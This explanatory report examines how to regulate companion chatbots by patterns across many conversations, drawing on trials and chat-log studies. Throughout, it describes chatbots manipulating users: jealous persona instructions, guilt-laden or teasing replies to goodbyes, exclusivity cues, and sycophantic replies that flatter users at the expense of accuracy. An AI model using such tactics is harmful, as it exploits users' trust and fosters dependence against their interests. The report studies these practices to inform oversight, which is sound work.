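# Regulating Conversational AI by Interaction Patterns Rather Than Individual Outputs

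## What a rule about interaction patterns would cover

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a system trained on huge quantities of text to continue whatever text it receives. A companion chatbot is one built or used for a continuing social or emotional relationship, though legal definitions differ and some include general assistants such as ChatGPT. A chatbot's operator is the company that makes it available to users. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025. People also confide in general assistants. US surveys cited in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship.

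Most safety rules for conversational AI judge one message at a time. For example, the operator blocks a message that encourages suicide or sexualises a child. Some researchers and lawmakers now want oversight to cover patterns that build up over weeks, even when each message would pass such a check.

Nguyen and colleagues define emotional reliance as the extent to which someone turns to an AI for emotional support, and they do not treat it as a problem in itself. It becomes emotional overreliance when it grows compulsive or exclusive, or when it damages the user's own judgment. Relational harm is damage to the user's well-being or human relationships that arises through the relationship with the chatbot. Either can occur without the other, so a regulator who tries to prevent relational harm by regulating overreliance is assuming that the two are linked.

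### How a chatbot carries a relationship from one day to the next

A language model on its own keeps nothing between conversations. Each time the user sends a message, the operator's software assembles the text that the model uses to generate a reply. The user's sense of a continuing acquaintance comes from what the operator includes in that text and what the product does while the user is away from the chat.

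The block usually opens with persona instructions, which the user does not see. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, published some of the instructions for Ani, an anime-style companion from Musk's company xAI. They included "You are EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and an instruction to be possessive of the user. xAI instructed its other companions to ask a fun question or tell a random story whenever the conversation stalled.

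The model receives the instructions followed by the conversation so far, up to a limit on length, so the chatbot's earlier messages can influence its later ones. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which models how false beliefs grow in conversations between people and chatbots, found that this influence was the dominant pathway. It recommends testing whether a chatbot can recover after producing a harmful message, as well as whether it avoids producing one.

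Cross-session memory, meaning stored information about a user that the chatbot draws on in later sessions, gets around the limit. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explains that since April 2025 ChatGPT has used both "saved memories", such as facts the user has asked it to remember, and insights from all the user's past chats. The newer version keeps a continually updated summary of the user. Users can inspect and correct that summary, but according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it may omit details that the chatbot can still use, and the list of sources under a reply may not show everything that shaped it. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it. Users may therefore have no sure way of telling whether something they confided months earlier influenced a reply.

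Companion apps draw more attention to what they remember. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that on one platform, Nika AI, the companion writes a journal entry once a conversation passes fifty exchanges. The entry recounts the conversation and describes the companion's feelings about it.

Notifications reach users who have closed the app. Meta has tested chatbots that write first, following up on earlier conversations. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* quotes training guidelines for the project that gave one purpose as "to improve re-engagement and user retention". According to heise online's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request*, the bot follows up only within 14 days of a conversation and only if the user has asked it at least five questions, and it does not try again if the user ignores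 the first follow-up. Rauh and colleagues found cruder methods when they walked through five popular companion apps in November 2025. Three gave users in-app currency for opening the app each day, and two gave it for turning on notifications. Even the apps without daily rewards nudged users to return, for instance with messages expressing worry at their absence.

The last source of continuity is the hardest to point to because it lies in how the company chooses between versions of its model. Developers score a model's sample replies against reward signals and adjust the model towards replies that score well. They then try candidate versions on small groups of users and compare the results. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was markedly sycophantic: it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's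 *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add that people who tried this version were more likely to come back daily, and that OpenAI released it over the objections of an internal team that thought it too eager to keep conversations going.

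The measures of success selected for flattery without anyone having to write "flatter the user". xAI staff told Siddiqui and colleagues that Musk championed "user active seconds". OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that time spent is not a goal and that the company looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign of usefulness. Return visits are a better measure than seconds, but they don't distinguish people who came back because the answer was good from people who could not stay away.

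### Three targets for a rule

A regulator can write three kinds of rules. An output rule governs the content of each message, so a single message can break it. A design-feature rule governs how the operator builds the product, such as its notifications, rewards, memory or exit button, regardless of the content of any message. A pattern rule can be broken only by repeated or escalating conduct over many messages or sessions.

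The argument is mostly about exclusivity cues, re-engagement prompts, and chatbots' use of personal things users told them earlier. An exclusivity cue is a message suggesting that the chatbot understands the user better than the other people in their life do, or should replace those people. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes companions whose messages express distress at time the user spends offline or object to mentions of other relationships. A re-engagement prompt is a message or notification meant to keep a user from leaving or to bring them back. The standard example is the manipulative reply to a goodbye, which *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) looked for in six apps. When Rauh and colleagues told the app Nomi that they were going to unsubscribe and delete it, the reply included "Wait, please don't go!"

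None of these belongs by nature to one kind of rule. The wordings below are illustrations and come from no statute.

| Conduct | Output rule | Design-feature rule | Pattern rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity cues | No message may urge a user to drop friends or family | No persona instruction may call for jealousy | Cues to one user may not exceed a set rate over several weeks |
| Re-engagement prompts | No reply to a goodbye may use guilt | Notifications stay off until the user turns them on | The operator may not keep prompting a user who keeps trying to leave |
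| Remembered confidences | No message may use a confidence as a threat | Memory stays off by default, with a delete control that works | The chatbot may not return again and again to a confidence to prolong sessions |

Some of this conduct would also count as a dark pattern, which is a design that deceives or pressures users into choices they would not otherwise make. Despite the name, a dark pattern can occur in a single interaction, such as when a subscription screen shows a huge "yes" and a tiny "no".

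### Six weeks with an invented chatbot

In a hypothetical case, a user talks to a companion chatbot for six weeks and receives 100 messages a week. In the first week, one message is an exclusivity cue, something like "I think I get you in a way other people don't." The weekly count then rises to 2, 3, 5, 6 and finally 8, and by the last week the cues are more like "You don't have to explain yourself to them. You have me." The total is 25 cues in 600 messages.

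The operator runs a content filter over every message. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a real filter of this type, which can classify standalone inputs. It gives each input a score for each category of harm and marks it as flagged or not flagged, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). In the invented case, scores run from 0 to 1, the filter flags anything above 0.5, and no message in the six weeks scores above 0.08.

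An output rule that relies on this filter catches nothing. The operator could lower the threshold to 0.05, but that would flag a lot of ordinary warmth. A regulator could instead write an output rule against exclusivity cues as such, which would catch the first one in week one. This may well be the best rule available for blunt cues, because it is simple and acts early. It works less well for mild ones. "I get you in a way other people don't" might be harmless to someone who has just quarrelled with a sister, and a chatbot playing a part in a romance story will produce many such lines. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a supportive reply can be appropriate in itself while a long run of replies encouraging withdrawal from other people strengthens overreliance. A regulator should ban any cue that is unacceptable even once, and use a pattern rule only where one instance is tolerable but the accumulation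 is not.

A design-feature rule catches different problems depending on which component it names. If the persona had been instructed to be possessive, as Ani was, an inspector could have found this without reading any conversations. But if the instructions are bland, the user chose to turn on memory and notifications, and the cues multiply because training favoured replies that kept people talking, an inspector checking the features would find nothing wrong. A strict limit on memory might still slow the increase in cues by removing some of the material they draw on, but it would apply to every user, including those who like being remembered.

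A pattern rule could forbid more than 4 exclusivity cues per 100 messages over any two consecutive weeks. Weeks three and four together have 8 cues in 200 messages, exactly 4 per 100, which is allowed. Weeks four and five have 11 in 200, or 5.5 per 100. The operator would be in breach at the end of week five, before the worst week but after 17 cues have reached the user.

Such a rule can also mistake chance for escalation. Suppose a chatbot produces cues at a steady 4 per 100, each independent of the last. The chance that a given user gets no more than one in week one and at least eight in week six is about 0.4%. Among a million users, that is roughly 4,000 people whose records seem to show an escalation that is only luck. A regulator can avoid this by judging the average across many users, where a rise from 1 to 8 could not be chance. But an average can hide a small group whom the chatbot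 treats very differently, and they may be the people the rule is meant to protect.

Reading a sample of chats is a poor substitute for either. An inspector who reads one 20-message session from week one has an 80% chance of finding no cue. In week six, if the 8 cues are scattered at random, that chance falls to about 16%. The inspector will then probably find a cue, but will have no way of knowing that cues used to be rarer.

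### Locks, blocks and relational measures

*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) is the fullest attempt to sort existing regulation along these lines. It compares an Australian online-safety code, the companion-chatbot laws of California and New York, and OpenAI's voluntary policies, and sorts their measures into three groups. "Locks and blocks" limit exposure to harmful content. Locks are age gates, and blocks stop the chatbot from generating material such as encouragement to suicide. Relational measures address harmful dynamics between user and chatbot, for example by reminding users that they are not talking to a person or by moving someone in severe distress to a less emotive model. Accountability measures help outsiders hold the operator to account through complaint channels, annual reports to a regulator or a right to sue.

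They classify measures by purpose, so their categories don't correspond to the three targets above. Blocks are output rules. Most of the relational measures on their list are design-feature rules, since a reminder that appears every three hours does so regardless of what has happened in the conversation. OpenAI's switching of distressed users is closer to a judgment about patterns, but Fraser and colleagues note that OpenAI itself names reliable detection of distress as the bottleneck.

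Fraser and colleagues call content rules necessary but insufficient. Moderation developed for public posts, which someone can find and take down, whereas companion chatbots work in private conversations that go on for months. They argue that harm in these conversations rarely comes from a single message, because dependency and the reinforcement of damaging beliefs develop over time. They add that vulnerability changes with a person's health, isolation and access to other support, rather than being a fixed property of a group such as children, so the same message can be harmless one month and dangerous the next.

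*The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) takes this further by describing "emergent vulnerabilities", which arise through the interaction itself, so a law cannot fully list them in advance. *Are We Still Rational Actors?* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the risks as cumulative and concludes that one-off disclosure cannot address them. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because all three works rely on the same few tragedies, above all the deaths of two American teenagers, and none of them measures harm. Fraser and colleagues say that such incidents do not establish general causality and that nobody has settled how often true dependency occurs.

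Their doubts about reminders have better support. They point out that people can respond intensely to a chatbot while knowing what it is. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) draws on more than a year of research at the institute Data & Society, including conversations with users. It reports that participants were not confused about what they were talking to. Oduro wants states to restrict designs that encourage dependence or discourage users from disengaging, for adults as well as minors.

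Fraser and colleagues would go beyond any list of measures. They propose a general duty of care that would require operators to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests. They argue that operators have more power than users and profit from their reliance, and that rules aimed at particular risks leave this imbalance in place. In their view, meeting specific requirements should not be enough to fulfil the duty. An operator could meet a limit of 4 cues per 100 messages, for example, by holding its chatbot at 3.9. The researchers also concede that companies will press for certainty about their liability, and that similar pressure turned the broad duty first planned in the United Kingdom into a set of fairly specific rules. Operators cannot tell whether they comply with a vague pattern rule, but they can comply with an exact one without changing much.

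### What the evidence has to settle

Several technical papers start from the assumption that patterns of interaction do harm that single messages do not. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025) argues that even supportive or neutral replies can reinforce a bad state of mind through repetition, and *HRGuard* (2026) argues that turn-by-turn checks can miss harm that escalates gradually. Both introduce tools for catching such harm. Two rival explanations need to be ruled out. A handful of terrible messages might cause most of the harm, in which case better rules for individual outputs would be enough. Or people who are already struggling might both use chatbots more and fare worse, whatever the chatbot writes.

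A workable legal definition of the pattern must specify what counts as a cue, the period over which to count cues, and the level at which the count becomes unlawful. Trained people disagree even about simpler things. When Rauh and colleagues had pairs of researchers annotate the same apps, the pairs disagreed on about 6% of items on average, and on 12% of those in an open category for dark patterns that earlier research had not described. Many of the disputes were about how far an ordinary way of keeping customers can go before it becomes manipulation, and a pattern rule consists almost entirely of such questions of degree.

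*Can anyone check compliance?* The operator holds the conversations, which are among the most private records people create. An outsider can run a simulated-user audit, in which a scripted or AI-played user talks to the chatbot and someone scores the record, but the test has to last long enough for the pattern to appear. The invented chatbot would have passed a short test in its first week. Rauh and colleagues left each app alone for 4 hours and then for 25 to see what it would send, and they acknowledge that such short walk-throughs cannot show behaviour that emerges over longer use.

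## Experiments on how chatbot design changes use and well-being

Random assignment addresses the worry that people who are already struggling both use chatbots more and fare worse. It gives each version of a chatbot roughly the same share of struggling people, so any later difference between the groups probably comes from the chatbot. This holds only for what the researchers assign. In the largest trial of ChatGPT, they assigned a voice and a topic, but participants decided how long to talk, so the findings about time spent are open to much the same doubts as a survey's.

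### Replies to a goodbye

Some users say they are leaving, which gives the operator a chance to stop them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and two co-authors searched chat logs for 60 farewell expressions. These expressions appeared in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a well-being app, and in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and more than half of the longest conversations included one.

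To test how companion apps respond to a goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user. GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers saved the reply. They did this 200 times on each of six apps, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time. Two of the researchers then checked the replies for six categories of manipulation. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, produced none, and including it lowers the overall figure to 31%.

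The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", although only the replies were real. The coders agreed almost perfectly, but they had devised the categories themselves and analysed only the replies on which they agreed, so an inspector applying a statute would be less consistent. Still, it is much easier to judge whether a single reply is an attempt to stop someone leaving than whether a chatbot has become possessive over months of conversation. Every conversation was new and short, so the audit also shows that chatbots can try to stop users leaving without any history with them.

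De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the replies keep people chatting. In the main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, sent a goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies in an exchange on a fictional company's app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

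| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| User is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Leaving will hurt the companion | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressing the user to answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hint of something worth staying for | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
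| Physical or coercive restraint | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Goodbye ignored | 3% | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. The wording of the neutral reply differed between the two experiments.

All five replies kept people longer than the neutral one. A hint, "before you go, I want to say one more thing," was by far the most effective. People who received it stayed for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 after the neutral reply. The paper's headline claim that manipulation raises engagement "by up to 14×" is based on this comparison, in which people sent an average of about a quarter of a message after the neutral reply. In absolute terms, the hint added about 80 seconds and three messages, and some of those messages just asked what the one more thing was. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative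 reply and found that three quarters of the users had repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely.

Participants also rated how the reply had made them feel. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint. Anger helped explain the extra messages in all five manipulative groups but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick rebuke before leaving. Guilt and enjoyment did not help explain any of the effects. Participants gave these ratings after the chat and may have been guessing at their own motives, so the evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Still, operators will find it hard to argue that users stayed because they were having fun. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, those who received the hint stayed longer than those who received the neutral reply, even though they expected no more enjoyment from continuing.

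The follow-up also varied how long people chatted before saying goodbye, and the hint worked as well after 5 minutes as after 15. Because the tactic works with one message on someone who has barely used the chatbot, an output rule can prohibit it without a pattern rule. Some of the new chatbot laws already address farewells that appeal to guilt.

However, a rule that names guilt may target the wrong tactic. The reply about hurting the companion was the least effective of the five and among the most likely to put people off the app. In the later experiment, the hint did not put people off by any measure, although participants recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Fear of losing customers might therefore push companies to drop the needy replies and keep the hint, which works best. A rule against delaying a user's exit would cover both, but it would need an exception for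 useful messages with the same form, such as "before you go, do you want to save this?"

### Weeks with a warmer or more flattering chatbot

Eighty extra seconds is a small harm unless it happens every day, and De Freitas and colleagues did not follow anyone from day to day. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied a different feature over four weeks. They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday, and varied how strongly it behaved as if it wanted a relationship.

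The researchers trained a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a language model's internal activity while it generates text. This controlled the chatbot's personality more precisely than describing it in words. The vector pushed the model towards simulated emotion, humour, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. The researchers could add it at half or full strength, leave it out, or subtract it to make the model colder. Participants could not easily undo the setting by asking the chatbot to behave differently. Because everyone followed the same schedule, differences between the groups were due much more to the chatbot's behaviour than to the amount of use.

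Participants with the warmer settings became more attached than those with the colder ones. On 100-point scales, they were 6 points sadder that the week's conversations were over, felt 10 points more understood, and scored 6 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future. But the warm chatbots' lead in engagement ratings shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Attachment peaked at half strength, and full strength put people off. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and placed the typical 2025 model at about 0.3 on the warmth scale, so ordinary commercial chatbots were already close to the setting that produced the most attachment.

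The researchers describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a combination familiar from addiction research. They classed 23% of participants as showing it. They estimate that giving people a warm model instead of a cold one led to one additional person fitting this profile for every 23 people, or for every 11 when the warm model also discussed personal topics. "Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern, because each person's trend in wanting was based on four weekly answers to one question about sadness, and the average rise occurred mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot.

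The warm settings had no detectable effect on mental health. On a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being, the difference between warm and cold was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ.) Loneliness and social connection showed no clear difference either. The topic mattered slightly more. People who spent the month discussing their own emotions ended 0.06 standard deviations worse off in emotional health than people who spent it debating UK policy. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that the policy debates improved emotional health and the emotional conversations had no effect, but people were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

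Talking to a sycophantic chatbot slightly lowered people's satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week experiment, run in 2026, with 1,364 US adults. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and a fourth had no chatbot. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for the neutral group, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations. They were also nearly as inclined to take a problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. They did not spend less time with other people, and their mood was no worse.

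Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Flattery can do more harm there than in a typical chat, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. They also let 500 other people try all three versions, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, so letting users choose a personality is unlikely to solve the problem.

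Other trials found little evidence that companion chatbots harm the average person. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to three weeks of either Replika or word games, and the two groups did not differ significantly in their social health or relationships. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell faster over a semester among students with a well-being chatbot than among students without one, though the effect was tiny. But *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which texting a randomly chosen fellow participant every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. It notes that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped.

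### Design or time spent

A regulator could limit how chatbots behave or how long people use them. Most of the evidence for limiting time comes from a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or an expressive "engaging" voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice).

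Participants who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for how they had started. The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, and they treat the link as a correlation. Someone who quarrels with a partner in week two, for example, may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for loneliness on day one would not account for that.

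Random assignment produced small differences, some of them unexpected. With time spent held equal, people using either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people using text. On a dependence scale from 1 to 5, their estimated scores were lower by 0.07 for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the engaging one. Yet an automated classifier marked 14% of the engaging voice's messages as ignoring the user's boundaries, compared with 3% of text messages. The researchers suspect that in some of these cases the voice cut in before the user had finished. An inspector who counted such messages would have judged the engaging voice the most harmful version, even though its users were the least dependent.

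However, the engaging voice kept people talking for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, and holding time equal leaves out any harm the extra time did. The adjustment may also compare unlike people, because someone who types to a chatbot for six minutes a day may be keener on it than someone who talks to it for six. The adjusted results therefore don't show whether turning on the engaging voice would leave users better or worse off overall. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the small fall in loneliness across all the groups was due to ChatGPT or to something else, such as the season.

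In a later analysis of the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that a month of daily conversation shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. They also ran shorter experiments in which people were assigned by lottery to talk about an emotional experience for five minutes with either a chatbot or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of the chatbot group said they would choose a chatbot over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of the human group. The effect held for people who had originally asked for a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that choosing one kind of support makes people more likely to choose it again. That applies to human support too, and a preference for a chatbot over a stranger doesn't show that people will stop turning to their friends.

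These experiments give more causal support to rules about chatbot design than to rules about minutes of use, which have little. Warmth made people more attached when everyone had the same schedule, flattery lowered social satisfaction, and manipulative farewells lengthened conversations. Operators control all three design features. But attachment is not an injury, and none of these trials shows that a design made the average adult depressed or isolated. Trials could settle the question about time by assigning daily limits, such as 10 minutes for one group and 60 for another.

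### Whether the effects build up

A rule about interaction patterns needs evidence that repeated exposure to a design has an effect that a single exposure does not. Kirk and colleagues offer the most relevant comparison. In their four-week trial, the warm settings raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 6 points. In a second trial, in which 1,506 people had just one session, the warm settings had no effect on that intention.

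This may not be accumulation, because the researchers asked the two groups at different times. The four-week group answered right after their last conversation, while the single-session group answered a month after theirs, so one conversation might have had an effect that wore off. The optional farewell at the end, which took participants a little time, gives a better comparison because both groups had this choice straight after talking to the chatbot. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one session, and the chatbot's warmth influenced the choice only after a month. Even then the relationship was uneven, because people with the coldest chatbot also said goodbye quite often. Again, participants were not randomly assigned to one session or twenty.

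Ibrahim and colleagues found that the shift towards asking the chatbot for advice appeared early and then stayed about the same, which is what one would expect if a few flattering conversations were enough to cause it. But users' sense of being understood by the chatbot grew over the three weeks, and it grew faster with the sycophantic version. The chatbot kept no record of earlier conversations, so familiarity can grow on the user's side alone.

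In all of these trials, the assigned chatbot kept roughly the same character throughout. None tested whether escalation itself matters, which would require comparing a group whose chatbot's exclusivity cues rose from 1 to 8 per 100 messages with a group that received the same number of cues spread evenly. The trials support limits on persistent traits such as excessive warmth or flattery, which an inspector can find by testing the product, without tracking how each user's conversations change.

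### Memory

Kirk and colleagues tested cross-session memory by giving half their participants a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations and was instructed to use them. Participants scored this chatbot 84 out of 100 for seeming to remember, against 33 for the version without memory. But memory had no effect on how engaging they found the chatbot or on their emotional or social health. It moved them only 3 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, while the warm settings moved them 14 points. Even among people whose chatbot had no memory, the warm versions seemed more personalised than the cold ones.

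*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) tested whether better memory makes people more satisfied with a chatbot. Over four months, 40 people kept a diary with a chatbot called Luke. For each of the 1,872 sessions, the software randomly chose one of seven memory settings, which ranged from only a summary of past conversations to the summary plus the user's entire history. Satisfaction hardly differed between settings. This suggests that extra memory added little, but because every setting included the summary, the study can't show whether memory as a whole makes a difference.

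The study by Sumida and colleagues provides little evidence about harm. It measured satisfaction after each session, not dependence or well-being, and could not have detected a slow effect of any one setting because every user kept rotating through them. The more useful finding for a regulator is that the chatbot often failed to use facts it had stored. With the full history available, it answered 78.8% of direct questions about earlier conversations correctly, but mentioned only 7.9% of the same facts when the user alluded to them naturally. In the few sessions where users brought up something from the past, they were more satisfied if the chatbot picked up on it.

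*MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, found that users thought memory made it more personal. The chatbot also received data from a wearable device, so the study cannot separate the effects of memory and wearable data. So far, little experimental evidence suggests that turning memory off would protect people from becoming attached. However, the experiments tested only ordinary recall. They did not test a chatbot that tries to keep a user talking by repeatedly bringing up something they confided, so the results do not show that this practice is harmless.

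### Warnings

If users could recognise manipulation, regulators might rely on warnings and leave the product alone. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested this with an animated dog that sat beside the conversation and alerted the user when a classifier detected a dark pattern. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had scripted to flatter them, favour certain brands or steer them in other ways. One group had no help, two were briefed beforehand, and two received alerts as the manipulation happened. One of the briefed groups and one of the alerted groups also had to write a response before continuing.

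Only the simple alerts clearly worked. Participants who received them followed 53.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% in the group without help. Requiring a written response seemed to weaken the benefit, but with about 30 people per group, the difference could be due to chance. The briefings had no clear effect.

Almost nobody became better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged one that contained a dark pattern. They flagged sycophancy least often, in 4% of cases, and went along with it most often, in 77%. A regulator who waits for complaints would therefore hear very little about sycophancy. The alerts helped people resist manipulation without helping them recognise it, which is encouraging for warnings but bad for any rule that relies on user reports.

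Both tasks were practical and short, and the alerts concerned single messages. Someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year might react quite differently to a warning about it. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted for a month with a companion called Day, which followed conversational strategies that the researchers kept hidden until the end. Some participants felt "pushed" when Day kept probing their feelings. Learning about the strategies made some feel more in control and left others disenchanted. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether disclosure changes what people do next.

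### The people and harms that trials miss

Every trial that measured attachment or loneliness over several weeks recruited adults, mostly through online panels or universities. Some of the cases that brought companion chatbots to lawmakers' attention involved teenagers, and data on paid adult volunteers cannot show how a lonely 14-year-old responds. De Freitas and colleagues list adolescents among the groups that still need study. The chatbots in the trials also had more safeguards than some products on sale. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to report harm and end the session, and the MIT and OpenAI trial used ChatGPT with its normal safeguards.

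Averages are also poor at revealing rare, serious harms. Suppose a warm chatbot seriously harms 1 user in 1,000. Kirk and colleagues had about 800 people on their two warm settings, so there is a 45% chance that their trial would have included no such case. If it had included one, that person's decline would have moved the group average by far less than the margin of error. At the same rate, a company with 100 million users would have 100,000 cases. The null results on mental health are therefore good evidence about typical adults over a month, but they provide almost no evidence about deaths like those that prompted the new laws.

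Four weeks of short conversations may also be too little for the harms people worry about to appear. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, barely more than the required minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. Studies of longer use, such as *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed Character.AI users about a year apart, observe people who chose the product and how much to use it. An ethics board would have good reason to refuse a trial that assigned isolated people to spend several hours a day with a possessive AI companion.

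## What records of real conversations show

Chat logs record kinds of chatbot use that an ethics board would not let researchers arrange. One person in the studies below exchanged 121,415 messages with chatbots over 583 days, and another kept a single conversation going for 5,067 messages. Logs also preserve the chatbot's exact words. But researchers did not assign these people to their chatbots, so logs are weaker evidence of cause than the trials.

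### Two groups of donors

Six studies bear on the question, but five of them draw on just two groups of people.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The researchers found them through a public call, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support organisation. Nineteen people had usable logs, mostly of conversations with GPT-4o. *The Dynamics of Delusion* models messages from the same 19 people.

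The second group began with a survey. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 American adults who used Replika or Character.AI. They paid $5 for the survey and another $15 to anyone who shared their chat history, which 167 people did. Later, 110 participants talked once a week to a plain chatbot the researchers built on GPT-4.1. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, say they used transcripts from both parts of this project. Nguyen and colleagues appear to have used the same donors, since they also describe donations from 167 of 303 surveyed users, and Hwang and Li worked on both papers. Both papers also mention 110 people, but these are different selections from the same pool. Anything unusual about the donors will affect all three papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

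Only Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had a separate and much larger source: conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

| Study | People | Material | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | 19 who reported harm | 391,562 messages | 28 kinds of message |
| *The Dynamics of Delusion* | The same 19 | 390,447 messages | Whether one side's delusional messages predict the other's |
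| Hwang and colleagues | 303 companion users, 110 of whom joined a four-week study | Surveys | Users' views of their chatbots |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 110 of the donors | 114 conversations | Users' signs of overreliance, and visible harm |
| Chu and colleagues | Donors and four-week participants | 145 donated and 386 study conversations | How chatbots respond to distress |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude users | 1.5 million conversations | Potential to distort beliefs, values or actions |

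Neither group of donors represents chatbot users in general. The 19 came forward because something had gone badly wrong, and Moore and colleagues dropped logs that showed no sign of delusion, so they had no unharmed users for comparison. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages in these logs were sycophantic, but the same chatbots may have been just as sycophantic with other users. The paid donors chose what to hand over, and someone ashamed of a relationship with a chatbot could easily have withheld those conversations despite the $15 payment.

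### Inside nineteen delusional spirals

Moore and colleagues read samples of the logs and settled on 28 codes, such as the chatbot expressing romantic interest or the user expressing suicidal thoughts. A language model then read every message along with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well a code fitted. The researchers counted a code as present if its score reached a cutoff. To check the model, three people rated each of 560 messages. The model agreed with the majority 78% of the time, but it applied codes too often. The raters confirmed only 61% of the codes it assigned, so most of the rates in the study are probably too high.

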